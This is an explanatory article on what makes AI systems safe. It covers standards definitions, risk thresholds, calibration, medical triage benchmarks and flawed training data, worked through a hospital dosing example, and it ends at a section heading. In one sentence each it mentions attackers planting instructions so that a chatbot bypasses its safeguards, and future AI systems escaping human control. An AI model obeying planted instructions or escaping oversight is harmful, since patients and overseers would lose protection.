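# Safety of AI systems as protection from harm

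## What does it mean for an AI system to be safe?

An AI system is safe when its outputs and actions do not expose people, property or the environment to an unacceptable risk of harm. Engineers developed this idea of safety well before machine learning, in fields such as machinery and nuclear power. They now apply it to software that reads scans, steers cars, controls industrial plant or carries out computer tasks by itself. Safety differs from security, which is protection against deliberate attacks. An AI system can do serious harm without being attacked, for example because its developers trained it on bad data or its users gave it a job that it does badly.

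People who work on AI safety disagree about how much risk is acceptable, who gets to decide that, and which harms the word "safe" covers. Hardly any of them take it to mean "incapable of harm".

### From a wrong output to an injured patient

Most of the vocabulary comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which write technical standards for industry. They define the terms in *Safety aspects* (2014), usually known as Guide 51, which is written for the committees that draft individual standards. It covers products and systems of every kind and does not treat AI separately. ISO/IEC confirmed the 2014 edition in July 2025, so the definitions are current.

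Suppose a hospital uses an AI system that recommends drug doses. A clerk enters a patient's weight in pounds, but the software treats the number as kilograms and recommends a little over twice the correct dose. A doctor signs the order, a nurse gives the injection, and the patient's kidneys fail.

ISO/IEC defines *harm* as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Here, the harm is the kidney failure. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm. The mistaken recommendation is a hazard as soon as it appears on the screen, before anyone has acted on it. A *hazardous situation* is a circumstance in which someone or something faces a hazard, as this patient does because their treatment depends on that screen. A *hazardous event* is an event that can cause harm, in this case the injection. The injection may still not lead to harm, since a blood test might reveal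 the overdose while the doctors can still reverse it.

*Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity. The same software error can double the dose of a vitamin supplement or a chemotherapy drug, but the risks are very different. ISO/IEC break the probability down into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. This breakdown matters for AI because a model's error rate is only one part of risk. The hospital could lower the risk by buying a more accurate model. It could also lower the risk without changing the model, by restricting the system to a few well-understood drugs, having a pharmacist review each order, or measuring drug levels in the blood afterwards.

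ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines *safety* as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", where tolerable risk is the level accepted "in a given context based on the current values of society". The first edition had "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm". Guide 51 treats "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms, but other fields distinguish them. Billarand (2021), in *ISO/IEC Standard 53-940 Guide 51*, compares the guide with the model that the International Commission on Radiological Protection adopted in 1991. In that model, a radiation dose above a fixed limit is unacceptable. A dose below the limit is tolerable, and the remaining risk becomes acceptable only after the people in charge have reduced exposure as far as they reasonably can. A hospital that applied this model to its dosing software would keep reducing the risk after reaching the limit. ISO/IEC make a weaker demand in Guide 51, calling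 for the tolerable level to be reviewed when new technology or knowledge makes an improvement affordable.

To reach a tolerable level of risk, the people responsible identify who will use the system and how, list the hazards, and estimate and judge the risk from each one. They reduce any risk that is too high and estimate again, repeating this until the risk is tolerable. In ranking the ways to reduce risk, ISO/IEC put changes to the design first, guards and protective devices second, and information for users last. For the dosing system, a design change might be a ceiling in the code that no recommendation can exceed, a guard might be an infusion pump that sounds an alarm, and information would be a warning in the manual. Design changes come first because they tend to keep working, whereas guards can fail or people can bypass them, and people do not always follow manuals.

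### What the definitions leave open

The best-known definition written for AI in particular comes from the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for organisations that build or use AI. It states that AI systems should not, "under defined conditions", lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the framework, lists "safe" as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, along with others such as "valid and reliable" and "secure and resilient". NIST took its wording from ISO/IEC's 2022 vocabulary, *Trustworthiness* (ISO/IEC TS 5723), but the phrasing predates current AI. SEBoK's *Safety (glossary)* (2025), part of a reference work for systems engineers, traces it to a 1998 ISO/IEC standard on the integrity of systems and software.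 NIST is now revising the framework.

The two definitions cover almost the same harms, but in Guide 51 safety is a matter of degree, since some risk remains and somebody judges it tolerable. NIST's definition is about states of danger and does not specify how much danger is too much. Taken literally, it would classify most of hospital medicine as unsafe, because a potent drug endangers the patient even at the right dose. Only the phrase "under defined conditions" could allow for some danger.

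The developer will initially define those conditions. For the dosing system, they might be adult patients, a fixed list of drugs, weights in kilograms, and a pharmacist on duty. If a hospital then installs the software on a children's ward, NIST's definition doesn't determine whether it is safe there, because that use falls outside the conditions. This gives suppliers an incentive to narrow the conditions until they exclude every difficult case, which could make almost any system "safe" under the definition.

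ISO/IEC partly close that escape by requiring standards to consider *reasonably foreseeable misuse*: use that the supplier did not intend but that follows from readily predictable human behaviour. A doctor at the end of a night shift who accepts every recommendation unread is misusing the dosing system, and so is the clerk who enters pounds, but anyone who has worked in a hospital could have predicted both. The supplier therefore cannot exclude such misuse by labelling the system "for use by attentive staff". NIST similarly hold that a robust system should also keep potential harm to people low in settings its makers did not expect.

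The word "tolerable" also leaves open how much risk is acceptable. The considerations that ISO/IEC list are society's values, the balance between absolute safety and what is achievable, the demands on the product, and its fitness for purpose and cost-effectiveness. Nobody could derive from these how many overdoses a year a hospital should tolerate. In its vocabulary for electrical energy storage, the IEC advises deciding this case by case. NIST leave the metrics and thresholds to "human judgment" and, in the governance part of their framework, invite each organisation to align its risk management with its own principles and strategic priorities. Fearnley and Habli (2025) state in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that no universal standard of acceptable risk exists and that decisions about it involve value judgements.

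In practice, several parties make the judgement in turn. A standards committee may assess a known hazard itself and write the result into a product standard, or leave the assessment to the manufacturer. The hospital decides whether to buy the system and what to use it for, and the doctor decides whether to follow a given recommendation. The patient, who bears the risk, has no fixed place in this sequence, and "the current values of society" has to substitute for the patient's own view. NIST wants a broad set of interested parties to inform the decision to deploy a system, but its guidance is voluntary and the organisation chooses whom to consult.

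ISO/IEC use "safe" to mean protected from *recognized* hazards that are likely to cause harm, and not, as many people believe, from all hazards. The word "recognized" matters little for a helmet, because people have long known how helmets fail, but it matters more for a machine-learning model, whose developers often cannot list its failures in advance. Such a model can pass as safe only because nobody has yet found an input that makes it fail.

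### One model, two settings

Safety therefore depends on more than the model itself. Fearnley and Habli describe it as sensitive to context because it depends on the setting in which a system operates and on whether the system can do its intended job there.

As a hypothetical example, the dosing system might make 10,000 recommendations a year, of which ten are dangerous overdoses. If the system only drafts orders and a pharmacist catches nine of the ten overdoses, one a year reaches a patient. If ward staff notice and reverse half of the overdoses that reach patients, the hospital can expect one injury every two years. If the same model sends its orders straight to the pump, all ten overdoses reach patients, staff again reverse half, and five patients a year are harmed, which is ten times the risk. A hospital could reasonably call the model safe for drafting orders that a pharmacist checks,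 but unsafe for prescribing automatically.

That calculation depends mostly on an assumption about people, namely that the pharmacist catches nine in ten errors. If the pharmacist came to trust the software and caught only half, five overdoses would reach patients in the first setting, and its advantage over the second would shrink from tenfold to twofold. Tests of the model would not detect this, because the model itself would not have changed.

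Safety also depends on who the users are. ISO/IEC observe that employers can often control risk through training, procedures and compulsory equipment, which are absent when a product is used at home. They single out vulnerable consumers, who are at greater risk because of age, literacy, their physical or mental condition, or lack of access to safety information. If the developer sold the same dosing model as a phone app, an elderly patient with poor eyesight would have to do the work of the clerk, doctor, pharmacist and nurse. BSI's *Guidelines for safety related risk assessment and risk reduction*, a recent supplement to Guide 51, applies this idea to the drafting of standards by treating humans, machines and the operational context as jointly reducing risk.

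"Safe AI" is therefore a rather poor label. ISO/IEC discourage using "safe" and "safety" as adjectives even for simple products, because buyers will take them as a guarantee. They prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet" and recommend naming the objective wherever possible. For the dosing system, the description might be "does not recommend more than the licensed maximum for adults with recorded kidney function", which is clumsy but which a hospital could test.

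### Which harms count?

Even engineers differ on which harms safety covers. ISO 12100, the general standard on the safety of machinery (ISO, 2010), is narrower than Guide 51 because it leaves out damage to property, domestic animals and the environment. Joint government guidance on AI in operational technology, the computing that runs physical equipment, restricts "safety" to physical safety. Many people who write about AI now use the word more broadly, to include anxiety, discrimination, damage to democratic institutions and human extinction.

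Fearnley and Habli, who work on safety at the University of York, interpret the wider usage as an instance of *concept creep*, the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for the gradual widening of concepts to do with harm. One of Haslam's examples was bullying, which in the 1970s meant intentional, repeated aggression by stronger children against weaker ones. The word later stretched "vertically" to milder acts, such as unrepeated ones, and "horizontally" to new kinds of act, such as shunning a colleague at work. Fearnley and Habli use the engineering definition of safety as their baseline, which covers harm to health, property and the environment. It already includes severe psychological injury, such as trauma, as well as physical harm.

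They say the vertical expansion includes harms to emotional and mental wellbeing that are less severe than trauma. They cite researchers who want chatbot tests to include a mental-health benchmark, because a system that holds long, personal conversations can foster dependence or distress. They also find two horizontal additions, systemic injustice and existential risk. On systemic injustice, the UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) listed influence on democracy, biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the properties relevant to safety. Existential risk is the possibility that future systems escape human control and cause extinction or an irreversible collapse of civilisation.

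Such additions only sometimes change whether a system counts as safe. If the dosing system routinely gave too little pain relief to patients of one ethnic group, this bias would also be damage to health, so Guide 51 already covers it. A hiring system that turned down people from that group would injure nobody in the engineers' sense, so it would be unsafe only under a wider definition.

Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether the widening is progress, but they name benefits and costs. A broader meaning encourages developers to examine a system's effects on people and institutions along with its data and architecture, and to notice how one risk can contribute to another. It may also improve *safety cases*, which the UK nuclear industry introduced more than sixty years ago. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in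 a particular context. Because "safety" can now mean many things, the author of a safety case has to state which harms it addresses and for whom the risk is acceptably low. This benefit depends on someone demanding a safety case, since a developer who doesn't have to write one can leave the word vague.

The drawbacks they list include vagueness and overload. John Tasioulas, who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, complained after the 2023 AI Safety Summit that its declaration had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine the US workplace safety regulator taking on discrimination and layoffs too. The field has also split into camps, partly because some researchers do not want to be associated with effective altruism or longtermism, movements with close ties to work on existential risk. A loose concept also makes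 it easier to present a general gain in a model's capability as an advance in safety, a practice called *safetywashing*.

This account describes current usage convincingly but is weaker as history, because it compares quotations from recent documents with an engineering baseline and doesn't measure how usage changed over time. For existential risk, the order of events may even be reversed. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) finds that the focus on catastrophe is as old as the phrase "AI safety". If that is right, the engineers' meaning came later to this field, though it is older elsewhere.

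The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend a broad definition of AI safety, which they call the Safety Conception. A research project belongs to AI safety, on this definition, if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. They compare this with two narrower definitions, one limited to catastrophic harm from future systems and the other to the methods of safety engineering. They first argue that the broad definition better explains what belongs to the field. Research on the robustness of present-day models is central to the field but has no special link to catastrophe, and theoretical work on whether intelligent agents would seek power is equally central but is not engineering. Both kinds of research aim to prevent harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that large and small harms often share a cause. For example, a language model can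 produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training text.

Their second, practical argument is that a research community that ranked projects purely by how much harm they would prevent should prevent more harm than one that first discarded some projects for being too near-term or not technical enough. They also address the worry that work on catastrophic risks would then lose out. They reply that this work would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it prevents the most harm.

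The first argument is the stronger of the two. The second holds only if a community with the wider remit would rank projects by merit, which critics of an overloaded concept doubt. A field responsible for everything from copyright to extinction might spread its money thinly or follow fashion. The Safety Conception also doesn't settle what counts as harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini place some questions outside the field, such as whether those who wield power through AI do so legitimately, or how AI might help people flourish, but researchers within it mostly take for granted that the outcome they study is harmful. The conception also defines a field of research, so it would be little help to a hospital deciding whether to switch on a dosing system. The short list in Guide 51 is still more useful for that decision.

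### Accident, misuse and attack

The dispute so far has been about kinds of harm. A second dispute, about causes, is whether harm that somebody causes deliberately is a failure of safety.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use covers fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks and weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliable output and loss of control, and systemic risks cover effects on jobs and human autonomy. The report is the second edition of an assessment that governments commissioned after the 2023 summit. It is narrower than the 2025 edition because it concentrates on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and drops bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright. A specialised dosing model would fall outside its scope, but a general-purpose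 chatbot that a doctor asked about doses would fall inside.

In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) object to this breadth, which they found in the 2025 edition, and propose separating safety from security by intent. They define AI safety as a system's property of avoiding "unintended harmful outcomes to individuals, environments, or institutions" despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. Their definition includes psychological and systemic harms but excludes harm that someone causes deliberately. A chatbot that gives false medical advice because its training data were poor has a safety problem, while one that bypasses its own safeguards because an attacker planted instructions has a security problem.

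*Security* is the protection of a system, its data and its functions against deliberate attack. Lin and colleagues describe this as preserving confidentiality, integrity and availability, which means that outsiders cannot read protected data, alter it, or stop the system from working. NIST uses the same three terms and likewise lists security separately from safety.

Lin and colleagues use an example from computer networking to show why the division is useful. Alice sends Bob a message, which noise on the line may corrupt. She attaches a checksum, a short number that anyone can compute from the message by a public formula. Bob applies the formula to what he receives, and if his result differs from Alice's number, he knows that something changed on the way. This works well against noise but is useless against Eve, who wants to deceive Bob, because she can alter the message, compute a new checksum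 for it and send both. To stop her, Alice needs a *message authentication code*, whose formula also takes a secret key that only she and Bob share. Eve cannot produce a code that Bob will accept without the key.

If the message were a drug order, a checksum would detect a fault on the line that changed 5 milligrams to 50, but would miss the same change made by an intruder. The patient receives the same overdose either way, so the harm, as Guide 51 defines it, is identical, and a hospital estimating its risk has to count both causes. The remedies differ, which is a good reason to distinguish "safety" from "security" even though the work overlaps and a measure that helps one can sometimes hinder the other.

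Distinguishing safety from security by intent does not classify every case. Someone who gets a chatbot to write a fraudulent letter intends harm, so the case is not an accident. But this person has not stolen data, altered anything or broken into anything, so it is hard to call the request an attack on the system's "data, algorithms, or operations", which is how Lin and colleagues define the target of security. They acknowledge that misuse is difficult to classify. Bengio and colleagues avoid this difficulty by making malicious use a separate category, but this gives "safety" a much wider meaning.

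## How accurate must an AI system be when its errors can hurt someone?

The accuracy an AI system needs depends on how much harm each kind of error does, how common the dangerous cases are, and whether anyone is likely to catch an error in time. An app that suggests films can be wrong half the time without hurting anyone. A cancer-screening system can be right 99 times in 100 and still miss every cancer, if only one in 100 of the people screened has the disease.

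NIST defines accuracy as the closeness of results to the true values, or to values accepted as true. Developers of a system that sorts cases into groups usually report the share of cases it sorts correctly. NIST recommends also measuring how often the system misses a dangerous case (a *false negative*) and how often it flags a harmless one (a *false positive*). It notes that some types of failure cause more harm than others.

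### Why overall accuracy misleads

Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 patients for a disease that 100 of them have. A program that labels every patient healthy, without looking at any data, is right about the other 9,900 and therefore 99% accurate, but it misses all 100 patients who are ill.

A model with 90% *sensitivity* (the share of ill people it flags) and 95% *specificity* (the share of healthy people it clears) would find 90 of the hospital's ill patients and miss ten. It would clear 9,405 healthy patients and raise false alarms for the other 495. Its overall accuracy would be about 95%, four points lower than that of the program that ignores the data.

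Only 90 of the model's 585 alarms are real, or about 15%. The share is low because the *base rate*, the proportion of patients who have the disease, is low. Healthy people outnumber ill people 99 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces more alarms than a high detection rate among the ill. If 10% of the patients had the disease, two thirds of the same model's alarms would be real, and if one in 1,000 had it, fewer than 2% would be. A developer who tested the model on equal numbers of ill and healthy people would find that about 95% of its alarms were real, a figure that would badly mislead the hospital. This is one reason NIST wants test sets to represent the conditions of expected use.

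To compare policies by the harm they do, the hospital has to weight each kind of error. In the table, a false alarm counts as one unit of harm and a miss as 100. The table also includes a third policy, flagging everyone.

| Policy | Ill patients missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 100 | 0 | 99% | 10,000 |
| Use the model | 10 | 495 | about 95% | 1,495 |
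| Flag everyone | 0 | 9,900 | 1% | 9,900 |

Flagging nobody is the most accurate policy and also the most harmful. Using the model does about 15% as much harm, but that figure depends on how heavily misses and false alarms are weighted. The model prevents 90 misses but causes 495 false alarms, so it does less harm than flagging nobody only if a miss is more than 5.5 times as bad as a false alarm. A miss is easily that much worse for a deadly but curable infection that a second blood test can confirm, but it may not be for a slow cancer that would never have harmed the patient, if every alarm leads to surgery.

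*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) graded language models by the harm their medical errors could do, whereas most medical tests of these models count correct answers. Its cases were based on 100 electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist for advice about a patient, with details altered to protect the patients' identities. For each case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions on a scale from 1 (doing this could cause severe harm) to 9 (failing to do this could cause severe harm). A model could make an *error of commission*, such as recommending a dangerous drug, or an *error of omission*, such as leaving out a vital test. The overall score gave mild, moderate and severe errors weights of 1, 8 and 24.

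One case concerned a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma who wanted to continue taking the cancer drug nivolumab after a severe reaction to an infusion. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, advised going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to dampen the reaction. Both models recognised that the reaction was severe, so both might have passed a test of medical knowledge alone.

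Wu and colleagues tested 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering, and found potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. They also scored an imaginary adviser that recommends nothing. It had potential for severe harm in 37% of cases because it leaves out everything the patient needs. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors overall, so a test that only looked for false statements would have missed most of them.

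Wu and colleagues point out that these percentages are not injury rates. Their automatic grader often counted an action as omitted if the model had implied it without stating it, and a competent doctor might have taken that action anyway. But they counted an error as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe, which lowers the figures. The cases were mostly low-urgency outpatient problems, so the results may not apply to a hospital ward. Wu and colleagues chose the weights 1, 8 and 24 because nearby weights produced nearly the same ranking of models, and they did not measure whether a severe error is 24 times as bad for a patient as a mild one.

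### When to raise the alarm

Many models output a probability instead of a verdict, and someone has to choose the probability at which the hospital acts. Let p be the probability that a patient is ill, C_FP the harm of a false alarm and C_FN the harm of a miss. If the hospital acts, it does harm only if the patient is healthy, so the expected harm is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it does nothing, the expected harm is p × C_FN. Acting is better when

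(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the hospital should follow up any patient whose chance of being ill is above 1/101, or just under 1%. That includes a patient who is 98% likely to be healthy. In the screening example, a patient whom the model flags has a 15% chance of being ill and one whom it clears has a chance of about 0.1%, so the hospital should follow up only the flagged patients. If a miss were only five times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold would rise to about 17%, and the hospital should ignore the model because even flagged patients would fall below it. Software that picks the more likely answer has a threshold of 50%, which makes sense only if both errors are equally harmful.

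The formula assumes that p is correct, that the hospital knows both costs, and that these costs are the same for every patient to whom it applies the threshold. But a biopsy, for example, is riskier for a frail patient, so a false alarm does that patient more harm. C_FN should include only the harm that a correct alarm would have prevented, which is small if no treatment exists. The formula also treats each decision as separate, although 495 false alarms take up appointments that ill people need, and doctors may start to ignore alarms if they find that 85% are false. Finally, it minimises total harm regardless of who suffers it. The hospital cannot get the costs from the formula, because choosing them is a value judgement, like choosing a tolerable level of risk.

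### Calibration and abstention

A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. For example, about 20% of the patients to whom it gives a 20% chance of illness turn out to be ill. Poor calibration can lead to the wrong action even when the threshold is right. Suppose the model gives a group of patients a 0.5% chance of illness when the true figure is 2%. The hospital sends them home because 0.5% is below the threshold, which causes an expected two units of harm per patient. Following them up would have caused about one.

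Errors of this size are hard to detect. Among 200 such patients, the hospital would expect one ill person if the model were right and four if it were wrong, and chance alone can easily produce that difference. A well-calibrated model also may not be useful. A model that gave all 10,000 patients a 1% chance would be perfectly calibrated but would not help the hospital decide whom to treat. A model can also be calibrated across a hospital while underestimating the risk for children and overestimating it for adults.

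Language models add a further difficulty because a chatbot's stated confidence may vary with the wording of the request. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) criticises an earlier study for treating stated confidence scores as calibrated probabilities.

A system can also *abstain*, which means passing an uncertain case to a person. The value of abstaining depends on the reviewer as well as the model. Suppose a doctor's review adds half a unit of harm, in time and delay, and is always right. With the same weights as before, the hospital should clear patients whose chance of illness is below 0.5%, act at once on those above 50%, and send everyone in between to the doctor. If the doctor instead misses one ill patient in ten, review is worthwhile only between about 0.6% and 4.5%. Above that range, acting at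 once does less harm than risking the doctor's mistake.

Chatbots can hand over uncertain cases only if they recognise them, and many do this badly. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this ability from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The test has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields that include health, law and software engineering, and is meant to be hard enough that only an expert would know the answers. The models cannot search the web or use other tools, and are told to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. A separate model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The *hallucination rate* is the share of incorrect answers among all responses that were not fully correct, so it measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it does not know.

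Leading models differed widely on this measure in autumn 2026. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol had a rate of 55%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) had put Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at 50%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Gemini 4 Argon at 4%. The rates do not fall steadily with each release. Artificial Analysis (2026) had reported in September that OpenAI's rate dropped from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, but it rose again with GPT-6.2 Astra. Gemini 4 Carbon likewise has more knowledge than Argon but guesses more often.

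A model can have a high hallucination rate even when most of its answers are right, because the rate excludes the questions it answered correctly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the leaderboard for the current version of Artificial Analysis' benchmark, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 79% of questions correct and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, so Fable gave wrong answers to about 12 questions in 100, more than half of the 21 it did not answer correctly. Argon answered only 48% correctly but gave wrong answers to about 2 in 100.

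Which of these models is better depends on how harmful an error is. The net score adds one point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer, so a model gains by answering whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. If the penalty for a wrong answer were ten points, a model should answer only when it is at least 91% likely to be right. Fable's score would then fall to about −41 and Argon's to about 28, putting Argon ahead. The ranking reverses at a penalty of about three points. A hospital that lets a chatbot answer questions about drug doses has good reason to set the penalty well above that.

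The test has limits as a guide to safety. It measures recall of obscure facts without search tools, and a model that can look things up may guess less. It does not weigh errors by their consequences. It also scores an abstention as zero, so a model that declined every question in the 2025 version would have come fourth out of 36. In medicine, declining to answer is harmless only if someone else then answers the question, as shown by the 37% for the adviser that recommends nothing.

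### How much testing does a safety claim need?

Suppose a hospital will install a dosing system only if fewer than one in 10,000 of its recommendations is dangerous. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − f)^n. The usual approach is to find the f at which this chance is 5%. For small f, (1 − f)^n is close to e^(−nf), which equals 0.05 when nf is about 3. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n.

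Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 trials takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, which is three years of orders at a hospital that handles 10,000 a year. If one trial fails, the requirement rises to about 47,000. A supplier who reports 300 trials without an error has ruled out only failure rates above 1%. If the failure is a missed illness, only ill patients count as trials. To show that a screening model misses fewer than 1 in 100 ill people, the developer must test it on about 300 ill people without a miss. If 1% of people have the illness, a representative sample needs about 30,000 people to include that many.

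The rule assumes that the trials are representative of real use, but trials can miss rare conditions. If a dangerous drug interaction arises in one order in 100,000, about three quarters of test runs with 30,000 orders will not include it. The system could get this interaction wrong every time and still meet the hospital's limit on its overall failure rate. But the same system would be very dangerous in a specialist clinic that treats these patients every day.

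The 30,000 trials apply only to one version of the model and one population of patients. If the developer updates the model or the hospital opens a children's ward, the trials no longer support the claim. Accuracy can also fall during use even if the model stays the same.

The trials must also be independent, and rewording one case 30 times does not produce 30 independent cases. Wu and colleagues wrote ten variants of each of their 100 consultations, making 1,100 tasks in total, counting the originals, and found that results on versions of the same case were strongly correlated, at 0.5 to 0.85. By the standard formula for clustered samples, 1,100 such tasks provide about as much information as 115 to 185 independent ones. They allowed for this in their margins of error, but a reader who saw only the number of tasks would overestimate the strength of the evidence.

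### Testing chatbots on emergencies

A small number of distinct cases is also the main weakness of *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026). The study tested OpenAI's consumer health tool, launched in January 2026, on medical *triage*, which means deciding how urgently someone needs care. The researchers wrote 60 descriptions of patients and presented each in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race and sex. They compared the 960 responses with physicians' judgements on a four-level scale, from monitoring symptoms at home to going to the emergency department now.

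ChatGPT Health *under-triaged* patients in 33 of 64 emergency responses (52%), advising them to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It also *over-triaged* 65% of the patients who could have stayed at home by advising them to see a doctor, but it sent none of them to an emergency department. Ramaswamy and colleagues consider under-triage the more serious error because it can delay life-saving treatment, whereas over-triage mainly increases healthcare use.

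The 64 responses came from only four descriptions, which covered a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. In another test, on four textbook emergencies including stroke and anaphylaxis, none of the tool's 128 responses under-triaged the patient. Pooling the two sets lowers the failure rate from 52% to 17%, so the result depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers chose, and neither figure is a good estimate for real patients. The study is stronger evidence that the tool can recognize a warning sign and still discount it. In one response to the asthma case, ChatGPT Health described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor breathing but played it down because the findings did not prove immediate respiratory failure.

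The study also found that irrelevant details could change the outcome. In borderline cases, remarks by family or friends that made light of the symptoms raised the share of changed recommendations from 3% to 13%. For a patient who had thought about taking an overdose, a crisis-line banner appeared in all 16 responses when the description included only symptoms, but in none when it also included normal laboratory results. This is a failure because the patient is just as much at risk in both versions, and average accuracy would hide it.

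The answer format also matters. Ramaswamy and colleagues required a single letter from A to D and forbade clarifying questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave one version of each of the 60 descriptions to six other models, in several formats. On the four emergency descriptions, the models under-triaged in 17% of responses in the original format. The rate was 50% when the message read like a patient's own and the model could reply freely, and 21% when the model had to answer the same message with a letter. In every free-text failure, the model advised getting care the same day, which the graders assigned to the "24 to 48 hours" level because the scale has no same-day level.

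However, a model can do better when it answers in free text. In a separate experiment with a different asthma description, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. These results make it hard to treat 52% as a general failure rate for chatbots. They do not show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test it. Same-day care may also still be too late for someone struggling to breathe.

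A more recent comparison of answers to respiratory questions, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, found lower rates of under-triage. In high-risk scenarios, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 8% of responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. Each figure is based on only 50 responses, so the 8% result, four failures in 50, is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 19%. All the models in these triage studies are older than the ones that now lead the AA-Omniscience tables, so current systems may well do better. Showing that a current system under-triages fewer than one emergency in 1,000 would still require testing it on about 3,000 different emergencies.

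### Reliable parts and unsafe systems

Even a perfect measurement of a model's error rate would not establish whether the system around it is safe. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has long argued that reliability and safety are different properties and that a system can have one without the other. A reliable component performs as required for a given time under given conditions. If the requirement is wrong, or the component interacts badly with other components, it can cause harm while performing as required.

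NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999. Investigators concluded that the most likely cause was a brief signal from the sensors in the landing legs as the legs unfolded, which the software treated as touchdown, shutting off the engines while the spacecraft was still above the ground. In this account, no part broke, the signal was normal for those sensors, and the software followed its specification. The same kind of accident happens when a hospital clerk enters a patient's weight in pounds and the dosing software, which expects kilograms, correctly calculates a dose for the wrong weight. More accurate calculations would not help, but a form that accepts only kilograms and rejects implausible weights would.

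A safe system can also contain inaccurate parts if something else stops their errors from doing harm. Wu and colleagues found some support for this when they had language models review each other's medical advice. Some combinations scored better than the best single model, particularly when a strong model did the final review. Models did better at reviewing another model's advice than their own, by an average of 2.6 percentage points, probably because different models make partly different mistakes. Two checks that each miss one error in ten will together miss one in 100 only if their mistakes are unrelated, and the second check adds nothing if both miss the same errors.

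Adding a competent person to an accurate model does not always produce a better system either. Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised trial in which 101 physicians wrote treatment plans with or without AI. Physicians with access to GPT-5.4 scored higher than those with conventional resources but lower than leading models working alone, partly because they left out many of the good recommendations GPT-5.4 gave them. If they had adopted all of its recommendations, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they wrote and the model's advice. However, this result was calculated after the trial, and a doctor who adopted every recommendation would also adopt any that were badly wrong.

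The accuracy of components still matters under Leveson's distinction. Some components exist to prevent harm, such as the dosing system's built-in dose limit. If the hospital relies on that limit to make an inaccurate model safe, the limit has to work almost every time, and the hospital needs evidence that it does.

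## How does bad training data lead to unsafe decisions?

A machine-learning model reproduces the patterns in its training examples. If those examples are faulty, a model that learns them well will make faulty decisions, often confidently.

### How a model learns from examples

Suppose a hospital wants a model that predicts whether a patient with pneumonia will die. The developers collect the records of past patients. Each record has *features*, such as age and temperature, and a *label*, the answer the model should learn to give, which here is whether the patient died. The model calculates each patient's probability of death using internal numbers called *parameters*. A formula called a *loss function* turns the gap between these probabilities and the labels into a penalty. The training program adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this many times.

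A common loss function charges −log p if the patient died and −log(1 − p) if the patient survived, where p is the model's probability of death. If n patients look identical to the model and k of them died, the total penalty is

−k log p − (n − k) log(1 − p),

which is smallest when p = k/n. The model therefore does best by giving these patients the death rate in their records. If the hospital had wrongly recorded half of the deaths as survivals, the model would do best by giving half the true risk. Collecting ten times as many records with the same error would only settle the model more firmly on the wrong number.

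Medical records can mislead a model even if every entry is correct. The label may measure the wrong thing, or a treatment missing from the model's inputs may explain the outcome. An irrelevant detail may happen to correlate with the disease, or the records may leave out the kinds of patients the model will later be used on.

### A wrong label: cost in place of illness

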